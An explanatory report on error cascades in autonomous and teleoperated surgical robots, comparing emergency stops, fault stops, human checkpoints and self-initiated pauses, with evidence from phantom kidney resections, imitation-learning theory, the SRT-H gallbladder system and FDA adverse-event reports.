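# Error cascades in automated surgery and the mechanisms that pause or stop them

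## Automated surgery and what it means to stop it

In automated surgery, a robot and its software, together called an automated surgical system, carry out some of the steps without a person guiding each movement. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of automated surgery to 1991, with PROBOT, a robot for removing prostate tissue through the urethra. Most surgical robots in hospitals today are instead teleoperated, meaning that their instruments copy a surgeon's hand movements. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Its surgeon sits at a console and steers the instruments while watching a camera feed. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) noted that the da Vinci hardware could also move autonomously but was not approved to do so on patients.

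A surgeon who teleoperates a robot can stop cutting by holding her hands still, but an automated system continues until its program ends or something interrupts it. How the system gets from one movement to the next determines what can interrupt it and on what evidence.

### The control loop

Roboticists describe that process as a cycle of sensing, thinking and acting. In surgery, the thinking has two parts because the system must estimate where the anatomy is before it can plan a movement.

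The kidney-tumour system that Kilmer and colleagues built illustrates each step, though it has so far operated only on phantoms, which are artificial organs made of hydrogel. A depth camera records the exposed surface of the kidney from one side as a cloud of points, and software picks out the points that belong to the kidney. A neural network, trained in simulation on that one patient's anatomy, then estimates the parts hidden from the camera, including the rest of the kidney, the tumour and the margin (the shell of surrounding tissue that should come out with the tumour). A planner uses this estimate to work out the next cuts, and a person checks the plan. Two robot arms then carry it out, one holding the tissue with a vacuum gripper and the other cutting with an electrosurgical tool. The camera records the new surface and the cycle repeats.

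Only the point cloud in this chain is a measurement. The system infers the tumour's position from it and plans the arms' path from that inference. If the inference is wrong, the arms will follow the wrong path with undiminished accuracy.

An older way to locate the anatomy is registration, or aligning a scan or 3-D model with the patient's anatomy as it lies now. ROBODOC, a robot that mills cavities in bone for joint implants, relies on titanium pins that surgeons place in the patient's leg before a CT scan. The pins give the software fixed landmarks for matching the scan to the leg on the operating table. Bone's stiffness removes one source of error, but a badly located pin would still shift the whole plan. Yip and Das's claim that plans for bone can be registered "without fail" because bone does not deform therefore seems too strong.

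Soft tissue is much harder to align with a model because it sags and stretches, and cutting permanently changes its shape. A common alignment method, iterative closest point, shifts and turns the model until it best fits the measured points. Kilmer and colleagues explain that this method can settle on a wrong fit and that it fails as deformation grows. A new ultrasound scan does not easily solve the problem, because the cuts leave air gaps that ultrasound waves cannot cross.

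Open-loop control carries out a plan without using new measurements to correct it, while closed-loop control measures the result and adjusts. The terms can be ambiguous because one robot can have several loops. Practically every surgical robot closes a loop around its own joints, comparing where the arm is with where it should be, but this does not mean it also closes a loop around the patient. ROBODOC follows its planned route much as a factory milling machine would, so it is near the open-loop end with respect to the anatomy. The CyberKnife, a robot that aims beams of radiation at tumours, takes periodic X-ray images, tracks markers on the patient's body and updates its aim as the patient breathes. The kidney system falls in between because it repeatedly updates its picture of the anatomy during the resection, but each planned cut relies on the preceding image.

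In some newer systems, part of this work is done by a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and robot state into the next movement. *SRT-H* (2025), a gallbladder-surgery system from Johns Hopkins University, uses a high-level policy to plan the tasks and a low-level policy to generate the robot's trajectories. A system with an explicit model of the anatomy computes quantities such as the distance from blade to tumour, so an engineer can set a limit on that distance and stop the robot when it is crossed. A policy may not compute such quantities, in which case the engineer has to find something else to measure.

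### Levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a six-level scale for medical robots, prompted by the existing one for self-driving cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, later used a closely related scale to sort the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearances from 2015 to 2023. The table uses Yang and colleagues' definitions and gives a real system for each level that has one.

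| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands | da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control and the robot guides or restrains | Mako, an arm that holds the surgeon's bone-cutting tool inside a planned volume |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task, the robot performs it, and the surgeon monitors | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet along a treatment map |
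| 3, conditional autonomy | The system generates a strategy and a person selects or approves it | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None among the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no person needed | None |

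Lee and colleagues placed 42 of the 49 robots at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Their scale has no level 0, so purely teleoperated machines count as level 1.

Specialists do not all interpret the levels in the same way. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. Under the definitions in the table, level 4 requires the machine to make medical decisions, and a robot that mills a cavity to an approved plan makes none, so level 3 seems to fit better. Such differences are a reason not to rely too heavily on the level number.

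The scale is also incomplete as a guide to stopping surgery, because it mostly records who plans and who acts and leaves open who notices that the plan has failed. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that includes monitoring as one of four functions of autonomy: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. With TSolution One, the software generates the plan, the surgeon approves it and the robot executes it while the surgeon monitors a screen and the cutting tool. A robot can therefore reach level 3 while a person still does the monitoring. Yet Yang and colleagues describe a level 3 robot as one that can perform a task "without close oversight". If surgeons ever rely on that description and watch less closely, something else has to detect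 failures.

### What robots do by themselves in late 2026

Robots already routinely carry out some steps on patients, such as milling bone. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, then the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In radiosurgery, the machine delivers a planned dose while the clinician supervises. Gumbs and colleagues cite all three as autonomy that medicine has accepted without calling it that. Lee and colleagues also list the AquaBeam's waterjet and ARTAS, which harvests hair follicles for transplants.

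In general soft-tissue surgery, surgeons still do the operating. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a surgeon controls the camera and instruments on every da Vinci system. It cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that found the more advanced demonstrations of autonomous soft-tissue surgery had been done only on excised tissue and animals.

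The individual experiments fit that description. The kidney system has cut phantoms, and SRT-H has worked on eight excised gallbladders. In *A Supervised Autonomous Resection and Retraction Framework for Transurethral Enucleation* (Smith, Watts and colleagues, 2025), a system supervised by a person removed 97.1% of the targeted tissue from a prostate phantom, also made of hydrogel. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) also operated on the bowel of a live pig in 2022, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* (Τσαϊλάρη, 2026), a Greek news article. Phantoms do not bleed or breathe, and excised tissue has no circulation, so results from either are weak evidence of how a system would cope when a patient's condition changes during an operation.

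In the routine systems, a person settles the plan before the cutting begins. The experimental systems have to reinterpret the anatomy while they are changing it, and each reinterpretation can introduce a new error. The type of tissue doesn't separate the two groups, since machines cut the prostate and the cornea in patients, and both are soft. Regulation has not kept pace with the experimental systems. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, a post by an insurer, reports that the FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 on surgical robots leaves autonomous systems out of its scope.

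### Four things called "stopping"

People use "stop" for at least four mechanisms, which differ in who or what triggers them and what they can detect. A hypothetical case helps distinguish them.

A robot is cutting around a kidney tumour and should leave 6 mm of surrounding tissue on it, the margin Kilmer and colleagues aimed for. Halfway through, the margin tissue hides the tumour from the camera. When the gripper pulls the tissue aside, the tumour shifts further than the software's estimate allows for, and the next planned cut now runs through the tumour's edge. Such a cut can leave cancer cells in the patient or spread them. Surgeons often learn of it only when the pathology results come back, hours or days later.

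An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers, usually with a button. In practice that person is the supervisor, who watches the system and can approve, reject or halt its actions. The button helps only when the supervisor can see that something is wrong, such as an arm swinging towards a healthy organ or blood suddenly filling the view. Here the surface looks normal, so the supervisor has no reason to press the button.

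The robot triggers a fault stop when a self-check finds a hardware or software fault, such as a joint sensor reading that doesn't match the motor's or a camera that has lost its connection. In the example, a self-check would find no fault because every component works and the arm moves exactly as planned.

A human checkpoint is a point that the system cannot pass without a person's explicit approval. The kidney system has one for each updated cutting plan. A surgeon who sees the proposed cut drawn on the estimated anatomy would catch a cut that passes too close to the estimated tumour, and she might catch an estimate that plainly does not match the kidney in front of her. But if the estimate looks plausible and is wrong only at depth, the plan will look correct to her because it agrees with the wrongly estimated tumour. A checkpoint also cannot catch errors that arise between approvals. If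 the tissue slips out of the gripper in the middle of a cut, for example, the surgeon approved the plan for tissue that has since moved.

The remaining kind of stop is the self-initiated pause, which the system triggers when its measurements indicate a problem with the operation rather than the machine. In the example, the system might pause if the tumour's estimated position jumps between two images by more than the gripper's pull could explain, or if the surface after the last cut doesn't match the software's prediction. With suitable sensing, it could pause during a cut, when no approval is pending and the supervisor sees nothing odd.

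It works only if the error leaves some trace in the sensor data, and a tumour that moves beneath an unchanged surface may leave none. If the network that misplaced the tumour also produces the number used to trigger the alarm, the estimate and the check can fail together. Surgeons also often clamp the kidney's blood supply during this operation, so a pause for a false alarm can leave the organ without blood for longer.

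### The claim to test

Emergency stops and fault stops are well established on surgical robots. The da Vinci, for example, halts when its self-checks detect certain faults. Neither kind of stop is designed to catch the misplaced cut in the example. Concluding that automated surgery lacks the other two mechanisms would require checking many different machines.

That claim is already too broad for human checkpoints. Lee and colleagues report that current level 2 and level 3 robots require the surgeon to review and decide which automated actions the robot should carry out, though this checkpoint may come only once, before the cutting starts. A requirement to get the surgeon's approval again partway through is separate, and the clear example so far, the kidney system, comes from tests on phantoms.

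There is less evidence on self-initiated pauses. Gumbs and colleagues mention a proposal for "adaptive monitoring with automatic suspension thresholds", which suggests that not every system has them. But the phrase could equally refer to withdrawing a deteriorating program from use or to halting a cut in progress. A device may also have such a pause even if a research paper doesn't mention it. Machines that have treated patients for years are the most likely to have one. The CyberKnife, for instance, already tracks the patient's movement, which could be used to trigger a pause.

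To what extent are self-initiated pauses and human checkpoints during the procedure really missing from automated surgery? Where they are missing, what would it take to add them without making the operation more dangerous?

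## How a small error grows during an operation

A pause can help only after an error becomes detectable and before its damage becomes permanent. The way the error passes from one step to the next determines how long that interval lasts, or whether it exists at all.

### Steps that must all succeed

An operation can fail even when every step is fairly reliable, because it has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. The clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal, which SRT-H performs, has 17 steps. At 99% reliability per step, all 17 succeed about 84% of the time. At 95%, they all succeed only about 42% of the time. For all 17 to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail no more than about once in 1,700 attempts.

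*SutureBot* (2025), a benchmark for automated suturing, noted that learned policies often succeeded at single steps, such as lifting the needle or tying the knot, but described the complete process as an unsolved problem.

The calculation assumes that the outcome of each step is independent of the others, which is wrong for surgery. Kilmer and colleagues do not count the cuts in their kidney experiment as independent samples because the cuts in one procedure act on the same changing piece of tissue.

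Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of failing if no earlier step has failed, but that after the first failure the chance rises to 50% for every remaining step. (The 50% is invented for illustration.) The chance of an operation with no failures is still 84%, because the higher rate applies only after a failure. The other 16% of operations would contain an average of 1.1 failures each if the steps were independent, but contain about five in the cascade. Assuming independence can therefore give the right proportion of operations with failures and still badly understate the number of failures in them. A pause after the first failure can't undo it, but could prevent the roughly four that tend to follow.

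Dependence can also make error-free operations more common than the formula predicts. If failures share a cause, such as a mistake in locating the tumour, they cluster in a few operations. Multiplying average reliabilities then overestimates how many patients have a problem and underestimates how bad it is for those who do. The 99% figure may also not hold during an operation if engineers measured it by starting each step from a well-prepared scene, because in practice each step starts from whatever the previous one left behind.

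### An outdated picture of the anatomy

Many steps in an operation rely on the same estimate of where the anatomy is, so an error in that estimate can affect all of them. Kilmer and colleagues compared their network with three registration methods on phantoms of four kidneys, one per kidney, before any cutting. The registration methods misplaced the tumour's centre by 4.6 to 6.7 mm on average, and the network by 3.1 mm.

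Two of the registration methods failed because a kidney is smooth and roughly egg-shaped, and only a few of the camera's points cover the small bump of the tumour. The software can slide the model along the kidney's surface with hardly any change in the fit, so the fit can look good while the model shows the tumour in the wrong place. A stop condition based on the quality of the fit would probably miss this error.

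The network's 3.1 mm error does little harm at first, because the robot begins by cutting a ring 10 mm deep around the tumour, and that cut tolerates small deviations. But Kilmer and colleagues expect the error to carry over into the later cuts beneath the tumour, where it can be dangerous because the target margin is only 6 mm.

Once the robot starts pulling and cutting, any estimate of the tumour's position made before the first cut also goes out of date. To measure the resulting error, Kilmer and colleagues took CT scans of four phantoms at four stages of deep cutting and compared two ways of locating the tumour. One used a new camera image at each stage, and the other took the starting estimate and assumed that the tumour and its margin moved rigidly with the gripper. The estimated centre of the tumour was off by an average of 2.1 mm with new images and 6.3 mm under the rigid assumption.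 The larger error exceeds the whole margin.

The difference was much smaller for the surface that the robot should cut along, where the average error was 1.97 mm with new images and 2.13 mm under the rigid assumption, although a simple average of the four per-kidney figures for the rigid method is 2.66 mm. This comparison may understate the problem with using an outdated estimate. Kilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not account for deformation of the margin tissue itself, which they blame for the failures in their main experiment.

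### Imaging once and imaging before every cut

That experiment used 16 hydrogel phantoms cast from the CT scans of four patients. The re-imaging system operated on eight of them (two per patient), a single-image version on four (one per patient), and a board-certified urologic surgeon on the other four.

Both versions of the robot cut the ring, gripped the tumour by suction and then cut beneath it in slices 3 mm apart, pulling the tumour further away between slices. The re-imaging version took a new image and re-estimated the anatomy before each slice. The single-image version took one image at the start and then calculated the tumour's position from the gripper's position, as though gripper, tumour and margin were one solid piece. A resection counted as a success if a CT scan of the removed piece showed no tumour material on its outer surface.

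| | Re-imaging before each cut | Single image, rigid tissue | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful resections | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average margin per tumour | 6.4 mm (target 6 mm) | 3.8 mm (target 6 mm) | 4.3 mm (no fixed target) |
| Closest cut to the tumour, on average | 2.2 mm | Not measurable, because the cuts entered the tumour | 0.6 mm |
| Kidney tissue removed, on average | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
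| Average duration | 12 min 2 s | 6 min 31 s | 3 min 46 s |

Three of the four single-image resections punctured the tumour. The supervisor halted the fourth because the cutting tool came too close to the gripper's suction pad. The halted trial was a system failure, but it does not show whether completing the resection would have punctured the tumour, so three punctures in three completed resections is the more informative count.

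Kilmer and colleagues attribute the punctures to stretching, and the sequence probably ran as follows. The suction lifted the tumour and drew part of it into the cup. The gripper had not moved yet, so the calculated position stayed the same and was already wrong. When the gripper pulled, the tissue between the tumour and the kidney stretched, because one end followed the tumour while the other stayed attached to the kidney. The software treated that tissue as rigid and shifted the whole planned cutting surface along with the gripper, which put the cut nearer to the tumour than planned. Each later pull could add to the shift, and no new image corrected it. The margins were 2.2 mm too thin on average, and the tool entered the tumour where they were thinnest.

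The explanation fits the thin margins, but Kilmer and colleagues offer it as their intuition, and the single-image version by design took no later images that could confirm it. They add that a wide enough planned margin would have prevented the punctures. However, someone would have to predict the right extra width for each patient before the operation, and every added millimetre removes more healthy kidney.

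It is hard to say how much of the difference between eight successes and none came from the new images. In the re-imaging trials, a supervisor also had to approve each updated plan and sent some back, a repeated check that the single-image trials lacked, and a person had to restore the gripper's hold three times. In addition, the network that interpreted the new images had learned from simulations of kidneys being stretched and cut, while the single-image version assumed that nothing stretched. A third version that took new images but kept the rigid assumption would have helped separate the effect of the new images from the effect of accounting for stretching.

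The samples were also small. Two resections on copies of the same kidney are not independent, so a comparison matched by patient leaves only three pairs with a measured margin. The phantoms did not bleed, and they matched the anatomy that the network had learned, whereas a real tumour may change size or shape between the scan and the operation. The experiment is good evidence that assuming rigid tissue is unsafe for this task, but weaker evidence that re-imaging alone would make the task safe.

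A system can pause itself in response to an error only if it takes measurements that could reveal the error. The single-image version took no measurements of the tissue after its first image, so it had no data showing the stretching and could not have paused for it, however strict its threshold.

### Movements outside the training data

A learned policy can start a cascade without any registration. Engineers usually train such a policy by imitation learning, in which it learns to reproduce an expert's movements from recorded demonstrations. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns only from situations the expert encountered. If it then moves a gripper 3 mm too far to the left, few if any demonstrations will contain the resulting camera view, because experts rarely make that error. The policy's next movement is therefore less reliable and may lead to an even less familiar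 view.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how far errors can build up when a policy is trained to imitate an expert. Let e be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in a situation the expert would encounter, let T be the number of steps, and let each wrong step add a penalty of at most 1. The policy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as e × T². There are T chances for a first departure, each with probability at most e. After a departure, the training no longer guarantees anything, so in the worst case the policy also gets all the remaining steps wrong, up to T of them.

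With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is 10, so a policy that matches the expert 99.9% of the time could in the worst case get the equivalent of ten steps in a hundred wrong. If errors did not spread, the expected number of wrong steps would be e × T = 0.1, or one in every ten operations. Quadratic growth does occur in some constructed problems, such as one Kääriäinen published in 2006, where each prediction in a sequence takes the previous one as its input. For the same T and e, the expected number of mistakes in that problem is about 4.7.

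Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer trains a first policy on demonstrations and lets it run, errors included. An expert labels each situation the policy reached with the movement she would have made there. The engineer adds these examples to the original data, trains a new policy on the combined set and repeats the process. The policy therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes.

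DAgger limits the extra cost to roughly u × T × e, where u is the most that one wrong movement can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small. With u = 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. But if one wrong movement can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. The e in this formula is also different, because it measures errors in the situations that the policy itself gets into, which may be harder to handle.

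DAgger therefore brings its full benefit to surgery only for errors that a surgeon could repair. She can close a gripper again in the right place after it misses the tissue, but no later movement can undo a cut into a tumour. Most recent successes with learning from corrections come from tasks where mistakes are easier to recover from. *Compliant Residual DAgger*, for example, reports that human corrections raised success rates by over 60% on flipping a book and assembling a belt, both of which a person can reset and try again.

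*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from demonstrations alone. It analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability the policy gave to the expert's actual choice. For a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations needed then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the total possible penalty over the task has a fixed cap, that number need not grow with length at all. The analysis assumes that the family of policies includes the expert's own and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Under those conditions, it found that DAgger-style training has no general advantage.

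*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic result for robots. A chess program can choose exactly the expert's move, but a robot that chooses positions on a continuous scale will almost never match the expert exactly, even if it comes within a hundredth of a millimetre, so e in the older bound cannot be small.

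Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a cloned policy's final error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error in training. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves, if the policy responds smoothly and deterministically. At a hypothetical growth rate of 5% per step, an error of 0.1 mm would reach about 13 mm after 100 steps. In their simulation of one such system, the cloned policy eventually did worse than a controller that did nothing.

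They also identified ways to limit this error growth. The policy can output several movements at a time, which roboticists call action chunking, or draw movements from a learned distribution, as diffusion policies do. Another option is to collect demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Simchowitz and colleagues prove what can happen in specially constructed systems. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, which also moves continuously, and its performance did not get worse as the task got longer. Neither group studied tissue, so neither paper shows how fast errors grow in surgery. Their results do suggest examining mainly whether a surgical policy's demonstrations include recoveries and how the policy behaves slightly off the expert's path.

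### A system that corrects its own errors

*SRT-H*, which Ji Woong Kim and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025, is the best surgical example so far of training a system to recover from errors. It ran on a da Vinci robot and operated on eight excised pig gallbladders, none of which were in its training data.

The robot's high-level policy produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction and a correction flag. The task instruction names the next step, such as grabbing the gallbladder, and the corrective instruction describes a small adjustment, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera. The flag determines which instruction goes to the low-level policy. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the high-level policy processes the five latest camera frames every three seconds. The low-level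 policy generates about two seconds of motion at a time, an example of the action chunking that Simchowitz and colleagues found helpful.

The training data also contained failures that the developers set up on purpose. *SRT-H* describes how a person put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then demonstrated how to recover. The developers recorded about 18,000 normal and recovery demonstrations in total, and refined the high-level policy further with a form of DAgger. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset covering the same phase of the operation, also includes both normal and recovery manoeuvres.

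The system completed all 17 steps on all eight organs without a person correcting it, though it paused automatically for people to load clips and change tools. It corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, according to the news site ZME Science, which makes about 48 corrections in total. If each had fixed an error that would otherwise have ended the operation, the system would probably not have completed any of the eight procedures without them. Some of the corrections may have been unnecessary, so the count is only a rough guide to how many failures the system avoided.

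The high-level policy's accuracy makes the result more surprising. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the policy is 97% accurate on the next step, 95% on the correction flag and 70% on the corrective instruction, which has 18 possible values. At one decision every three seconds, a flag that is right 95% of the time would be wrong about once a minute.

This is probably because most of these errors can be corrected a few seconds later. If each instruction has a 70% chance of being correct, wrong ones do no damage and attempts are independent, the system gives a correct instruction within two attempts 91% of the time and within three 97% of the time. Such recoverable errors correspond to a small u in the DAgger bound, but they are recoverable only if each failed attempt leaves the tissue much as it was.

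The developers show three recoveries on video. In one, the grasper misses the gallbladder and tries again. In another, the clip applier overshoots its target. In the most serious, the clip applier reaches for both tubes that lead from the gallbladder instead of one, and the high-level policy corrects it. The system can still correct these movements because it has not yet closed a clip in the wrong place or cut anything.

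The system could also succeed eight times in a row and still have a considerable failure rate. Even if each step succeeded only 99% of the time after corrections, the system would complete eight operations in a row about a quarter of the time. The conditions were also easier than in a patient. The developers poured on red dye to imitate the look of blood, but dye does not keep flowing from a vessel as blood can. *SutureBot* adds that the tasks demand less dexterity than suturing.

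### Errors that nobody can undo or see

A robot can correct its own error only if the error is visible in the camera image and the robot can recover from it. A cut into a kidney tumour may meet neither condition. Kilmer and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding the approach in *SRT-H*, which they call impressively adaptable but dependent on detecting and correcting errors. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins is an author of both papers, and the two systems deal with different kinds of error.

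Hidden errors are also a problem for human surgeons. According to a figure that Kilmer and colleagues cite, 5.5% of kidney-tumour operations leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. The surgeon in their experiment avoided the tumour in all four phantoms but came within 1 mm of it every time, having to judge its position under the tissue from memory of the scan. An automated system that can estimate the hidden boundary may therefore have an advantage here, if its estimate is right.

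If the system does not detect an error, the cascade continues with no sign of trouble. Suppose the fourth of ten cuts opens the tumour. The system completes the remaining six cuts as planned, and each may look successful by every measurement available during the operation. Nobody has the chance to limit the effects of the fourth cut, because nobody knows it went wrong.

Checking the result of each step can stop some errors from carrying over into the next. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), a system for removing damaged tissue, gives each of its skills explicit conditions that must hold before the skill starts and after it ends. These conditions are based on camera images and the robot's movements, so the system can catch a missed grasp before the next step builds on it. In *SRT-H*, by contrast, such conditions are implicit in the learned high-level policy, so an engineer cannot inspect or tighten them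 one by one. But even explicit conditions can only cover what the sensors detect, so a cut that looked clean but had entered a tumour would still meet them.

The table sorts the errors in this section by whether anything during the operation can still limit them.

| Error | Can the system detect it in time? | Can anyone undo it? | What can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasper misses the gallbladder | Yes, on camera | Yes | Another attempt |
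| Clip applier goes for both tubes | Yes, before it closes | Easily, until it closes | Correction or a pause before closing |
| Tumour shifts as tissue stretches | Only with a new image, and not always then | Yes, until the next cut | New image, and a pause if the plan no longer fits |
| Tool cuts into the tumour | Often not before pathology | No | Prevention before the cut |

Self-correction therefore reduces how often an automated system has to stop, but does not remove the need. Krieger said on the radio programme Science Friday that the gallbladder robot could adapt to small displacements, such as a clip that misses the artery at first, and that a supervising surgeon could always stop it and take over. That leaves the decision to stop with a person. None of the high-level policy's three outputs is a request to stop because the operation is going wrong, and its automatic pauses were for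 clips and tools.

A system with no output for reporting an error it can't fix may try one repair after another. The number of repairs might then serve as a warning. If a procedure normally needs about six, the system should probably pause when a run has already needed fifteen, even if each repair seemed to work. A hidden error may not lead to repeated repairs. To catch it, the system has to pause before the tool touches the tissue, while a new image can still show that the planned cut is in the wrong place.

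## How surgical robots in hospitals fail and stop today

Most of the evidence on fault stops comes from teleoperated robots, where a surgeon is already at the controls when the robot halts.

### How a robot detects its own faults

The stop mechanism of RAVEN II, a research robot for teleoperated surgery, is public because the robot's design is open. Its control software turns the surgeon's hand movements into motor commands, while a separate safety processor controls the brakes. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes how a watchdog timer connects the two. The software continuously sends pulses to the safety processor. If the pulses stop, the timer runs out and the processor applies the brakes. A crash should therefore stop the robot, because a crashed program sends no pulses. The software also checks the electrical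 current in each motor command and stops sending pulses when a command exceeds the safe limit.

The surgeon can also stop RAVEN II. The brakes engage whenever she lifts her foot from a pedal, and an emergency stop button halts both the software and the safety processor.

Alemzadeh and colleagues tested what these mechanisms miss by deliberately corrupting values in the robot's software while it replayed a recorded surgical movement. They tried 23 scenarios with false inputs from the surgeon's console or errors in the robot's calculations. The current check stopped the robot in nine of them, but six led to unintended movements, collisions or broken cables. Most of the others did no harm.

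In another test, researchers corrupted the commands sent from RAVEN II's software to its motors. The arms jerked abruptly and cables snapped. The software had probably checked each command before it was corrupted, and the robot had no hardware to check what reached the motors.

Some faults caused unnecessary stops. When a corrupted message wrongly reported that the safety processor had halted, the software halted and stopped sending pulses, which made the safety processor actually halt. Restarting clears such a fault if it was temporary, but a loose cable would cause it again after each restart. These results come from RAVEN II, a research robot, as it was in 2015, and a commercial robot may have hardware checks that it lacked.

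### Recoverable and non-recoverable faults

The da Vinci classifies many of its faults as recoverable or non-recoverable. The team can reset the robot by hand after a recoverable fault but has to stop the robotic procedure after a non-recoverable one (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*). These terms can cause confusion because *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026), a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, also applies them to the patient, classing minor bleeding as recoverable and an injury to a major blood vessel as non-recoverable.

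A typical recoverable fault is a disagreement between two sensors on the same joint. An earlier version of *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) lists the most frequent error codes in reports to the FDA, and the nine codes for this disagreement appear 213 times. Either sensor could be wrong, so the software no longer has a reliable position for the instrument. The robot stops and shows an error on the surgeon's console and on a touchscreen for the rest of the team. A blinking yellow light means the team can clear the fault without switching off the power. Once they clear it, the surgeon resumes where she stopped.

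A red light means the robot has to shut down, but the team may still be able to finish the operation with it. In *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, Ogihara, Omata and colleagues (2024) reviewed 544 robotic chest operations at a Tokyo hospital. In one, a doctor beside the patient was using an electric scalpel when the da Vinci detected an abnormal current and stopped immediately. The team restarted it and continued the operation. The hospital had three other problems with the robot as a whole, including an unplugged power cable, and restarting the robot resolved each one.

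The parts of a da Vinci surgical robot exchange messages over digital links and resend any that fail to arrive. Too many retries trip a watchdog, which raises error 23. In a case reported in 2012, the robot raised this error repeatedly as a non-recoverable fault about three and a half hours into an operation on a patient's pancreas. The surgeon could not control the arms, and restarting the robot did not solve the problem. The team converted to open surgery, finishing the operation by hand through a larger incision. Conversion carries its own risk because someone must first remove the instruments from the patient, which Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues warn can be difficult without a sense of touch.

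The Tokyo hospital also had five problems with robotic staplers, which seal tissue with staples and then cut it. In three of them, the self-checks stopped the cut. One of these cuts stopped partway through an artery to the lung, after loose staples had jammed the blade's groove. Ogihara and colleagues attribute the jam to a staple size that did not suit the tissue's thickness. The doctor at the bedside finished the cut with a mechanical stapler, and the artery did not bleed.

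This comes close to a self-initiated pause, since the original mistake concerned the tissue and every part of the stapler may have been working properly. But the stapler stopped only because the mistake had jammed the blade. If the wrong staples had not jammed it, the same check would probably have let the cut continue. The case also shows that stopping immediately can leave a patient with a half-cut artery, which matters when choosing a safe state.

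### Fourteen years of reports to the FDA

To see how often such faults disrupt surgery, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues searched more than 2.9 million records in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. They picked out reports on robots for minimally invasive surgery and removed duplicates. They then used software to extract the type of operation, the malfunction and the surgical team's response from the free text, and checked the results by hand.

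"Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery: A Retrospective Study of 14 Years of FDA Data" counts 10,624 reported events between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, so there were roughly six reports per thousand operations. In 1,104 of the events, the team interrupted or abandoned the robotic procedure. They restarted the robot in 334 events, converted to another technique in 780 and rescheduled the operation in 270. Some events involved more than one of these responses.

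The table shows the main types of malfunction. One report can appear in several rows.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Restarted | Converted | Rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Unintended instrument operation | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 31 | 93 | 21 |
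| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 231 | 330 | 133 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 53 | 145 | 94 |

The "unintended operation" category includes instruments that moved without a command and instruments that failed to work at all. It makes up 10.1% of reports by the count in the table, although the study's abstract gives 8.6%.

System errors are faults that the robot's own safety mechanisms flag. They make up only 5% of the reports but account for more than two-thirds of the restarts and about two-fifths of the conversions. Few of these reports mention an injury. Arcing, broken pieces and unintended operation led to far more injuries but very few restarts, so the robot's self-checks may not have caught most of these problems. For example, a torn instrument cover can let current burn nearby tissue while the joints and motors work normally.

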